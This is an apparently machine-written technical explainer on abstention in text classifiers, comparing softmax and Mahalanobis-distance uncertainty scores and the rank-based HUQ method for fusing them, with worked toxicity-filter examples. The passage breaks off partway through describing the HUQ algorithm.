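# Combining Mahalanobis distance and softmax uncertainty by rank in text classifiers

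## Abstention in text classifiers and the two kinds of uncertainty score

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as toxic or harmless, or one of twenty discussion topics. In selective classification, the model may abstain on some inputs, which then usually go to a person. It decides when to abstain using an uncertainty score, which should be higher for predictions that are more likely to be wrong. Two kinds of score need only a single trained neural network and little computation. Softmax scores use the class probabilities in the network's output and are high for texts near the border between classes. Density scores use the network's internal representation of a text and are high for texts unlike the training data. Each kind misses errors that the other can detect, so several recent methods combine the two. They combine ranks instead of raw values because the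 raw values have no common scale.

When a toxicity filter on a discussion site mislabels a post, it either removes a legitimate post or leaves abuse standing. Moderators could correct these mistakes, but they have time to review only a small share of the posts. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) had this situation in mind in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, where they proposed Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ), a rule for merging the two kinds of uncertainty score by rank. They point out that toxicity is a matter of judgement, because people define it in conflicting ways and implicit or ambiguous cases can make up more than 90% of the toxic material in a dataset. Many of the filter's errors will probably be on posts that human readers would also disagree about.

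*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions $(f, g)$. The function $f$ predicts a label, and $g$ outputs 1 to accept the prediction or 0 to abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs that $g$ accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs. Suppose the filter handles 1,000 posts a day and mislabels 80 of them, and the moderators can read 100. Coverage is then 90%. If the uncertainty score places 50 of the 80 mistakes among the 100 deferred posts, 30 mistakes remain among 900 automatic decisions, and the selective risk is 3.3%. Deferring 100 posts at random would remove about 8 mistakes and leave the risk unchanged at 8%.

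In practice $g$ compares the uncertainty score with a threshold, so only the order of the scores affects which posts reach the moderators. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same point about softmax outputs, which must rank predictions well to be useful for abstention but need not be believable as probabilities. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities so that predictions made at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking.

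### Softmax response and entropy

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one. Write $p(y=c \mid x)$ for the value that text $x$ receives for class $c$. Softmax response (SR) is one minus the highest of these values:

$$U_{\mathrm{SR}}(x) = 1 - \max_{c} p(y=c \mid x).$$

Entropy takes all the classes into account:

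$$U_{\mathrm{Ent}}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(y=c \mid x)\,\log p(y=c \mid x).$$

A post with class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an SR of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 (with natural logarithms). At 0.55 and 0.45, the SR is 0.45 and the entropy is 0.69. With two classes, the scores always rise together, so a classifier defers the same posts whichever score it uses. With three classes, they don't always rise together. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give an SR of 0.5, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

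SR needs almost no extra computation, since the network computes the probabilities anyway, and it is a hard baseline to beat. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. On ImageNet photographs, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with SR and more than 20% with dropout. Nearly a decade later, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still treats the highest class probability as the standard score for deciding which cases to refer.

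Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that a softmax classifier can be highly confident about an abnormal input that lies far from the decision boundary. For example, a post in slang absent from the filter's training data may fall far on the "harmless" side and receive a probability of 0.99. The probability depends on which side of the boundary the post is on and how far it is from the boundary, not on whether any training posts were nearby.

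### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues proposed measuring that missing quantity with the Mahalanobis distance (MD), the distance from a text's feature vector to the nearest class centre, scaled by the covariance of the training features. The feature vector $h(x)$ of a text $x$ comes from the penultimate layer, the one just before the output, and has 768 entries in a common size of language model.

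After training, one pass over the $n$ training texts supplies everything the score needs. The centre of class $c$ is the average feature vector of its $n_c$ texts,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i),$$

and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, records how features spread around their own centres:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}.$$

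The score for a new text is the distance to whichever centre is closest:

$$U_{\mathrm{MD}}(x) = \min_{c}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

Strictly, this is a squared distance. Some authors take the square root, which doesn't change the order of the texts. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the classes share one matrix because a single class often has too few examples for a stable estimate of its own.

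For example, with two features, four harmless training posts might sit at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four toxic ones at (8, 0), (4, 0), (6, 1) and (6, −1). The class centres are then (0, 0) and (6, 0). The variance around these centres is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, with no correlation, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ multiplies squared horizontal differences by 0.5 and squared vertical differences by 2. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against confusing $\Sigma$ with the covariance of the whole dataset, which here would have a horizontal variance of 11 because it would include the gap between the two classes.

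Class probabilities can be computed from the same quantities. Lee and colleagues note that if each class has a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. For classes of equal size, each probability is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d^2$ is the squared distance to that class's centre. Three new posts then score as follows.

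| New post | Features | Plain distance to nearest centre | MD | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless post | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Post midway between the classes | (3, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Post in an unfamiliar direction | (0, 3) | 3 | 18 | 0.0001 |

The last two posts are the same straight-line distance from a centre, but MD is four times higher for the unfamiliar one because training posts vary little in the vertical direction. SR is highest for the midway post and the same for the unfamiliar and ordinary posts. Moving the unfamiliar post to (0, 30) raises its MD to 1,800 but does not change its SR.

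The contrast is less stark on real data. Lee and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then mixed in photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the familiar images, using the highest softmax probability rejected 32% of the house numbers, and using plain Mahalanobis distance rejected 55%. Extra steps, such as slightly perturbing the input and combining distances from several layers, raised the Mahalanobis result to 96%. However, rejecting unfamiliar images is a different task from finding wrong predictions, which is what a toxicity filter has to do.

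### Two relatives of MD, and why the feature space matters

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) presents Robust Density Estimation (RDE), a method designed to catch maliciously altered texts. RDE compresses the features with kernel principal component analysis, then fits each class its own covariance in a way that resists outliers. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of the same name, DDU, which also gives each class its own Gaussian but scores a text by its density under all the Gaussians together instead of its distance to the nearest one.

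Yoo and colleagues compressed the 768-dimensional features of the language models BERT and RoBERTa because some directions have almost no variance, with covariance eigenvalues near $10^{-12}$. Inverting such a covariance matrix gives those directions enormous weight, so a trivial deviation can dominate the distance. To handle outliers, they used the Minimum Covariance Determinant, a classical estimator that looks for the most compact subset of training points and computes the covariance from it.

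The HUQ paper's formula for DDU is the density itself, which is high for familiar texts. An uncertainty score must be low for them, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, uses the negative logarithm of the density.

All three density scores assume that unfamiliar texts have unfamiliar features. This assumption fails under feature collapse, when the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as ordinary ones, so distances computed from those features cannot distinguish them. Spectral normalisation, a common countermeasure, divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value during training. This limits how much the layer can increase the distance between two inputs, but does not by itself prevent the layer from shrinking that distance. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore combine it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its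 output and help keep distinct inputs distinct. In the HUQ experiments, Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to one linear layer, the penultimate layer of the classification head.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually treat SR and entropy as measures of aleatoric uncertainty, and MD, RDE and DDU as measures of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If annotators split evenly over a sarcastic post, collecting more posts like it will not make the correct label clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it shrinks with more data. For example, posts in new slang are no longer unfamiliar to the model once similar posts are in the training set.

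Using softmax response (SR) for aleatoric uncertainty and Mahalanobis distance (MD) for epistemic uncertainty is a working convention, not a derivation. The Bayesian theory behind it starts from a distribution over plausible models. The entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which is aleatoric, plus the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is epistemic. A single trained network is only one draw from that distribution, so SR and MD are stand-ins for these two terms, and their sum has no particular meaning.

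The two scores also don't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues show that softmax entropy on unfamiliar inputs can be low, high or intermediate, and can differ between networks trained on the same data. They describe feature density as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty that depends on a well-behaved feature space. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that RDE, a density score with a separate covariance for each class, also captures some information about the class boundary.

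Still, the convention is used in practice. The library described in *probly* (2026) reports DDU's density as epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy as aleatoric. It gives no total by default, and it uses only the entropy for abstention. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that screens patient records for signs that a doctor suspected HIV. The system decides automatically only if a record passes both a check on the class probabilities, labelled aleatoric, and a limit on the Mahalanobis distance, labelled epistemic.

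Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate how the two kinds of score differ using "two moons", a toy dataset of 2,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. They colour the surrounding plane by each score in turn. SR and entropy are high in the strip between the crescents, where the classes meet, but low in the empty regions far from any data. MD and RDE show the opposite pattern, and HUQ is high in both places. The figure shows the geometry but does not measure the number of errors avoided or how often real texts fall in either region.

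Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar comparison on images. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then showed them pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing were spread across the whole range. Feature density separated clothing from digits only in the network with spectral normalisation and residual connections. In two older designs without them, the densities overlapped. Density could not distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones, even in the network that separated clothing from digits.

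### The risk-coverage curve and AUC-RC

A comparison of uncertainty scores should not hang on one choice of threshold, since one site may defer 2% of its posts and another 20%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every possible coverage. To draw it, sort the $M$ test predictions from least to most uncertain, keep the first one, then the first two, and so on, and record the error rate each time. AUC-RC, the area under this curve, is the sum of those error rates. With $e_j = 1$ if the $j$-th prediction in the order is wrong and 0 otherwise,

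$$\text{AUC-RC} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j.$$

A lower sum is better. With four predictions, one of them wrong, a score that ranks the error as most uncertain gives risks of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which sum to 0.25. If the error ranks second most uncertain, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which sum to 0.58. The sum rises to 1.08 if the error ranks third and to 2.08 if it ranks as least uncertain.

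The steps between these sums grow from 0.33 to 0.5 to 1. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that AUC-RC therefore puts too much weight on a few confident mistakes. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the size of the whole test set instead of the number of accepted predictions. In the example, every step would then be 0.25. Switching to this metric changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. The HUQ papers use AUC-RC, so a handful of very confident errors can noticeably change their results.

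AUC-RC is a sum with one term per test prediction, so it also grows with the size of the test set. In the 2023 paper, SR on ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model, has an AUC-RC of 71 on the ToxiGen toxicity data (about 900 test texts) and 3,529 on Amazon reviews (29,600 test texts). Dividing by the number of texts gives roughly 0.08 and 0.12, which reduces the gap from a factor of fifty to a factor of one and a half. Some papers, such as *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024), include this division in the metric. Raw values in the HUQ paper are comparable only within one dataset, and even there, if two classifiers have equally uninformative uncertainty scores, the more accurate one has a lower AUC-RC.

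Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, therefore report a normalised version:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rand}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here 0 corresponds to abstaining at random and 1 to an oracle that ranks every error as more uncertain than every correct prediction. Under random abstention the expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, which gives an AUC-RC of 1.0 in the four-prediction example, compared with 0.25 for the oracle. The normalised score is then 0.56 if the error is ranked second most uncertain, and −1.44 if it is ranked as the most confident prediction. A negative score means that the ranking is worse than random abstention. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules,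 normalises the same area in the opposite direction, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

The 2025 paper also computes the area for only the first half of the rejection curve, from no abstention to abstention on 50% of cases. Few hospitals or moderation teams could manually handle more than half of the work they had hoped to automate.

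## Converting the two scores to ranks

Softmax response (SR) and Mahalanobis distance (MD) have very different scales. In a two-class toxicity filter SR never exceeds 0.5, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half. MD has no upper limit, and its typical size grows with the number of features $d$. Averaged over the training texts, the squared distance to a text's own class centre equals $d$ exactly, because the covariance matrix in the formula comes from those same texts:

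$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\bigr) = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\bigr) = d.$$

With 768 features, an ordinary training text therefore has an MD of about 768. If the features are Gaussian, MD has a standard deviation of about 39. Adding SR changes the total by at most 0.5, so it will hardly ever change the order of two texts.

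The scores for the six posts below are invented but realistic in size. The last three columns show each post's rank on each score, from 1 (least uncertain) to 6, and the average of the two ranks.

| Post | SR | MD | SR + MD | SR rank | MD rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 0.01 | 640 | 640.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New slang | 0.03 | 1,310 | 1,310.03 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Mild complaint | 0.08 | 705 | 705.08 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
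| Quoted insult | 0.22 | 790 | 790.22 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Dry joke | 0.41 | 690 | 690.41 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Sarcastic jibe | 0.48 | 760 | 760.48 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The raw sum puts the posts in the same order as MD alone. If moderators can read only two posts, the sum selects the slang and the quoted insult, while the average rank selects the quoted insult and the sarcastic jibe, which is hardest for the classifier to label.

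### The ranking function

Vazhentsev and colleagues write $R(u, D)$ for the rank of a score $u$ in a sorted reference set $D$, and require a higher score to have a higher rank. A count satisfies their description:

$$R(u, D) = \#\{x_i \in D : U(x_i) \le u\}.$$

Dividing by the number of reference texts, $N$, gives a value between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{F}_D(u) = \frac{R(u, D)}{N}.$$

This is the empirical distribution function, the share of reference texts whose score is no higher than $u$. The fused score is a weighted average of two such shares, with weight α on the softmax rank and 1 − α on the density rank. The table uses α = 0.5.

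The system sorts the two lists of reference scores once and stores them. For each new text, the system looks up where its scores fall in those lists. In timing tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, their hybrid score took only 0.02% longer to compute than MD alone.

Suppose a seventh post arrives with an SR of 0.30 and an MD of 800, and the six posts above are the reference set. Four of them have an SR no higher than 0.30 and five have an MD no higher than 800, so the new post has ranks of 4 and 5, an average of 4.5 and a normalised score of 0.75. A post with the same SR and an MD of 1,300 would also score 0.75, because no reference post lies between 800 and 1,300. So the requirement that a higher score always has a higher rank holds for texts inside the reference set, but new texts can share a rank. A larger reference set makes this rarer. (A later section covers the choice of reference texts.)

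### What ranking keeps and what it loses

Ranking keeps the order, which is all that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC) uses. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the area for a whole population of inputs instead of a finite test set, and rewrites it using the distribution function of the confidence score. Let $v$ be the share of inputs that are no more uncertain than a given input, and let $e = 1$ if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. Working through the definition gives

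$$\text{AUC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,e \cdot \ln\frac{1}{v}\,\right].$$

An error in the middle of the order has a weight of 0.69, and an error at the boundary of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6. The score affects the area only through $v$, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the area unchanged. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev explain informally in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts* that ranking does not affect how SR or MD performs alone but makes the two easier to mix.

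Squared MD and its square root have the same ranks, so they give the same fused score. With a weighted sum of SR and raw or linearly rescaled MD, taking the square root can change the order of the texts.

Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them. The slang post is 520 units of MD above the next post, and the quoted insult is 30 units above the one below it, but each gap counts as one rank. If the slang post had an MD of 13,100 instead of 1,310, its average rank would still be 4. Any text that scores higher than everything in the reference set has a normalised rank of 1, however much higher it scores.

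Ranking also enlarges small differences. An accurate classifier gives most texts an SR close to zero, and ranking spreads those texts over most of the scale from 0 to 1. Two posts with SRs of 0.001 and 0.004 may be hundreds of ranks apart in a large reference set, although the classifier is almost certain about both. Experiments are needed to show whether that difference helps predict errors.

Averaging can place a post that is fairly high on both scores above one that is extreme on only one, as it places the quoted insult above the slang post. Changing the fusion weight can reverse this order. At α = 0.3, the slang post comes first with 4.8, followed by the quoted insult with 4.7 and the jibe with 4.6.

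The average of two normalised ranks is not a normalised rank. If the two ranks were independent, only 2% of texts would have an average above 0.9, since a text must be near the top on both scores. Reading a fused score as a percentile requires ranking it again. Vazhentsev and colleagues do this in a table of examples, where each value is the share of test texts with a lower score. The sentence "He was really scared", which the classifier correctly labelled neutral, has values of 0.01 for SR, 0.62 for MD and 0.25 for the hybrid score.

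### Tied softmax scores

A very confident network can give many texts exactly the same SR. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability close enough to 1 rounds to 1, and SR becomes exactly 0. With two classes, this happens once the network's raw output for the leading class exceeds its raw output for the other class by about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit.

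*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured the effect of rounding errors on image classifiers. For a vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the rate of rounding errors was 92% at 16 bits, 82% at 32 bits and 1.9% at 64 bits. The area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over test images and multiplied by 1,000, fell from 7.6 to 3.5 to 0.95 as precision rose. For a convolutional network with 94.4% accuracy on the same images, going from 32 to 64 bits only changed the area from 5.620 to 5.617. The paper recommends converting the raw outputs to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. Another remedy is to compute SR by adding up the probabilities of the other classes, because floating-point formats can store very small numbers even when they would round one minus that number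 to 1.

The definition of $R(u, D)$ in the HUQ paper does not specify how to rank any texts that remain tied. Suppose 400 of 1,000 reference texts have an SR of exactly 0. Each gets a normalised rank of 0.4 if we count the texts with an equal or lower score, but 0 if we count only those with a lower score. This makes no difference with SR alone, since the 400 texts stay together at the bottom, but it can change the order under a fused score. For example, suppose a tied text has an MD rank of 0.9 and a text just above the tied group has an MD rank of 0.6. At α = 0.5, counting only lower scores gives them fused scores of 0.45 and 0.50, so the second looks more uncertain. Counting equal scores as well gives 0.65 and 0.50, so the first does. The usual compromise in statistics is the midrank, the average position in the tied group, which is 0.2 here.

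Ties also complicate evaluation, because the measured area can depend on the order in which a file lists the tied predictions. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of abstention in image classification, avoids this by using the expected error rate under a random ordering within each tied group.

### Why the rank average is not total uncertainty

Vazhentsev and colleagues introduce their method with the Bayesian decomposition of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Both parts are amounts of information in the same unit, so adding them makes sense. Ranks have no such unit. A text's rank depends on the other texts in the reference set, so replacing those texts can change the rank even when the classifier and the text stay the same.

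Ranks also cannot show how uncertain a classifier is overall. One classifier might be right 99% of the time and another 60%. If each uses its own test texts as the reference set and there are no ties, the normalised ranks for both run evenly from near 0 to 1 and average about one half. The same fused score of 0.8 could therefore go to a text that the first classifier almost certainly labels correctly and to one that the second probably gets wrong.

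The decomposition suggests which two scores to combine, but it does not justify a weighted sum of their ranks or determine the weights. The rank average has to be justified by how well it orders errors.

### Checking the direction of each score

A rank average treats every high score as a warning, so each ingredient must rise with uncertainty. Two-class tasks offer an exact way to check this for softmax scores. Let $m$ be the smaller of the two class probabilities, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Then

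$$U_{\mathrm{SR}} = m, \qquad U_{\mathrm{Ent}} = -m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m), \qquad p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} = 1 - 2m.$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and their difference is the top-two margin. SR and entropy rise with $m$, but the margin falls, so its sign needs reversing. All three then rank any set of texts in the same order and therefore have the same AUC-RC.

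The 2023 results fit this closely. With ELECTRA on the two-class ToxiGen data, SR and entropy both have an AUC-RC of 70.97. On ParaDetox, also two-class, the values are 27.17 and 27.23, and rounding probably explains the small gap. SST-5 has five sentiment classes, so the two scores can order texts differently, and the values are 446.07 and 448.66.

The 2025 medical paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues reports inconsistent results for predicting from hospital notes whether a patient will die. On the normalised area for the first half of the rejection curve, SR scores 0.38, but entropy and the top-two margin both score −0.27. On the full curve, SR scores 0.55 and the other two score −0.75. Because the task has only two classes, the three results would have to be equal on each measure if higher values meant the same thing for all three scores.

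The most likely explanation is that the entropy and margin scores had the wrong sign in this experiment. The paper describes lower entropy as a sign of greater uncertainty, which is backwards, and it defines the margin as $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$, which is high for confident predictions. Entropy and margin also agree with each other, as they would if both were reversed. This is an inference from the published numbers, and a mistake in compiling the table could produce the same pattern.

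Other results in the paper suggest that the problem is confined to the mortality results. On five two-class mental health tasks, SR, entropy and margin have identical scores and standard deviations. All three score −0.29 on the anxiety task, so a negative value is not enough to show that a sign is wrong, since a correctly oriented score can also rank errors badly. In the mortality results, the disagreement between equivalent scores points to a mistake. This mistake probably did not affect the hybrid of SR and MD, because the hybrid scores 0.45 on the mortality task, above both SR (0.38) and MD (0.37).

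DDU needs the same care, because the 2023 paper gives it as a density. Ranking it in that form would send the most familiar texts to the moderators first. The paper's code presumably took the negative logarithm or made a similar correction, since DDU's AUC-RC on ParaDetox is 15.3, well below SR's 27.2 (lower is better).

Some fusion methods can correct a score with the wrong sign. Gogulapati combined softmax and distance scores using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an error from a weighted sum of its inputs and can give any input a negative weight. An audit found that one input was the highest class probability, although the standalone score was one minus that probability. Switching from one to the other flips the sign of one coefficient and leaves the predictions unchanged. A rank average with α between 0 and 1 has no negative weights, so it cannot correct a reversed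 score.

### Other ways to put the scores on one scale

A similar problem arises when search engines merge keyword matching with semantic similarity. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) notes that combining scores keeps information about their size but needs a suitable normalisation, while combining ranks works even when the scales are incompatible. *Know When to Fuse* (2024), on searching legal texts, considers normalising scores by min-max scaling, z-scores or a percentile-based method.

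Min-max scaling maps the lowest reference score to 0 and the highest to 1. A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A third option, specific to MD, converts the squared distance into a probability using the chi-squared distribution. The table shows all three for the MD values of the six posts, assuming 768 features for the chi-squared column.

| Post | MD | Rank ÷ 6 | Min-max | z-score | Chi-squared |
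|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 640 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.0003 |
| Dry joke | 690 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.56 | 0.02 |
| Mild complaint | 705 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.49 | 0.05 |
| Sarcastic jibe | 760 | 0.67 | 0.18 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Quoted insult | 790 | 0.83 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.72 |
| New slang | 1,310 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 1.00 |

Min-max scaling uses only the two most extreme reference texts to set the scale. Here the slang post squeezes the other five into the bottom quarter. If its MD were 13,100, they would all lie below 0.02, and the density score would have almost no effect on how the classifier orders them. Z-scores use every reference text, but an extreme value still inflates the standard deviation. They suit scores with roughly similar, symmetric distributions, but the SR of an accurate classifier is usually far from symmetric, with most values near 0 and a long tail.

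But unlike ranks, min-max scaling and z-scores both preserve how far the slang post is from the others. Averaging SR and MD on either scale puts the post second, behind the sarcastic jibe, whereas it was third with ranks.

The choice between min-max and z-scores matters little if the fusion weight α is tuned. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that search rankings are not sensitive to the choice among reasonable linear scalings, because a different weight can compensate for a change of scale. With one fixed reference set, min-max and z-scores can produce exactly the same order. Both multiply each score by a constant and add another constant, so the order of the fused scores depends only on the ratio of the two multipliers, and tuning α can reach any ratio. Changing the weight cannot turn either method into a rank average, because converting scores to ranks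 is not linear.

The chi-squared conversion needs no reference set once the class centres and covariance are known. In *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) use the standard result that if the features of a class are Gaussian, squared distances to its centre follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. Their uncertainty score is the probability that such a distance would be smaller than the one observed. They interpret the remaining probability as the chance that the input belongs to the class, but it is actually the share of class members expected to lie further from the centre.

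Ordinary training does not make features Gaussian, so Venkataramanan and colleagues change it. Their method splits varied classes into more compact clusters and treats each cluster as a separate class. It also adds a loss that pulls members of a class together and pushes different classes apart. Before measuring distances, they compress the features to the directions that account for 95% of the variance. A toxicity filter with standard training uses none of these steps. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that real features violate the Gaussian assumption, and identifies feature vector length as a strong confounder that makes MD worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

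With many features, the chi-squared scale is also very steep. At 768 features, every text with an MD above roughly 900 scores above 0.999, so the conversion compresses extreme distances almost as severely as ranking does. If real distances vary more than the Gaussian model predicts, many ordinary texts will score near 0 or 1. Ranks avoid this because they use the observed distribution instead of an assumed one. However, ranking doesn't change the order of the texts, so if long feature vectors inflate the MD of ordinary texts, those texts will still rank too high.

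Vazhentsev and colleagues argue for ranks on general grounds but do not test them against z-scores or min-max scaling, so their gains over SR and MD do not show that ranking is the best way to combine the two. Fusion on another scale can fail. In Gogulapati's experiment on CIFAR-10, a logistic regression on standardised softmax confidence, entropy and feature distance separated errors from correct predictions less well than confidence alone. The chance of scoring a random error above a random correct prediction was 88.1% for the fusion, 92.3% for confidence and 82.2% for distance. The distance measure was simpler than MD because it ignored correlations between features, and the experiment used one network trained once. Gogulapati suggests that the fusion may have done worse because the fitting procedure optimises the likelihood of the error labels, not the order of the predictions.

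## Switching between the scores by region: the HUQ rule

A weighted average of ranks applies the same formula to every text. But softmax response (SR) may be more reliable on familiar texts than on those far from the training data, and Mahalanobis distance (MD) is poor at distinguishing ambiguous familiar texts from clear ones. HUQ therefore chooses a formula based on how familiar the text is. DDU, the 2021 method with one Gaussian per class, already did something similar.

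### DDU's either-or rule

Mukhoti and colleagues compute a feature density and a softmax entropy for each input, and check the density first. If it is low, they treat the input as out-of-distribution and ignore the entropy. If it is high, they use the entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous or clear.

The paper sets the cut-off at the 99% quantile of training-data density. This presumably means the density that 99% of training inputs exceed, since a literal reading would make almost the whole training set unfamiliar. The paper's pseudocode also has a sign problem. It stores the log density as "epistemic uncertainty" and flags inputs at or above the threshold, so anyone who copied it would flag the most familiar inputs.

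The Gaussians also imply class probabilities, so in principle they could measure ambiguity as well as familiarity. But Mukhoti and colleagues show that the Gaussian parameters that best describe where the features lie are usually not the ones that best predict the labels. In a synthetic dataset with 4% label noise, the Gaussians assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that the noise had made ambiguous. DDU therefore measures ambiguity with the softmax layer and familiarity with the Gaussian density.

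They give two reasons for ignoring the entropy when the density is low. The first is that aleatoric uncertainty depends on the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$, which is undefined where $p(x) = 0$, that is, for inputs that the data source never produces.

The other reason is that different networks can give the same unfamiliar input very different entropies. Suppose two toxicity classifiers, trained on the same posts, are given a post in new slang. One gives "toxic" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 0.69. On a sarcastic post, both classifiers give "toxic" a probability of 0.5, so each prediction and the average all have an entropy of 0.69. The disagreement over the slang post reveals a gap in what the classifiers have learned, but ranking by either classifier's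 entropy alone would make that post look more certain than the sarcastic one.

Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two inputs can have averaged predictions with about the same entropy while the second has clearly higher epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks equals the total minus the epistemic part, so it must be lower for the second input. At least one network therefore has lower entropy on the second input than on the first.

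Keeping the two signals separate helps when choosing which data to label next. In one experiment, the pool held about 1,000 clean handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, and each method started with 20 labelled images and added five at a time. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels when density was used to choose the images. Accuracy peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy, because that method kept selecting ambiguous digits that did little to improve the classifier.

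Abstention is a different problem, since an ambiguous post and an unfamiliar post may both be worth sending to a moderator. DDU sorts inputs into three groups but does not specify which of two posts from different groups to send first. Vazhentsev and colleagues also object that DDU relies only on density for inputs it classifies as out-of-distribution. Some of those inputs lie between the dense and sparse regions, where softmax may still help.

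### The HUQ algorithm

HUQ uses the regions to compute a single score. It takes a reference set $D$, two thresholds $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$, and a fusion weight α. With MD and SR as the two input scores, HUQ scores a new text $x$ as follows.

1. Compute the MD and SR of $x$.
2. Define the in-distribution (ID) region as all texts with an MD of at most $\delta_{\min}$.
3. Collect the reference texts in that region into a smaller list, $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$.
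4. If $x$ is ID, compare its SR with $\delta_{\max}$. Above the threshold, $x$ is ambiguous in-distribution (AID), and its score is the rank of its SR in the whole reference set.
5. If $x$ is ID but not AID, its score is the rank of its SR in the smaller list.
6. If $x$ is not ID, its score is the weighted average of its MD rank and SR rank, both in the whole reference set.

As a formula, with $R(u, D)$ for the rank of score $u$ in $D$:

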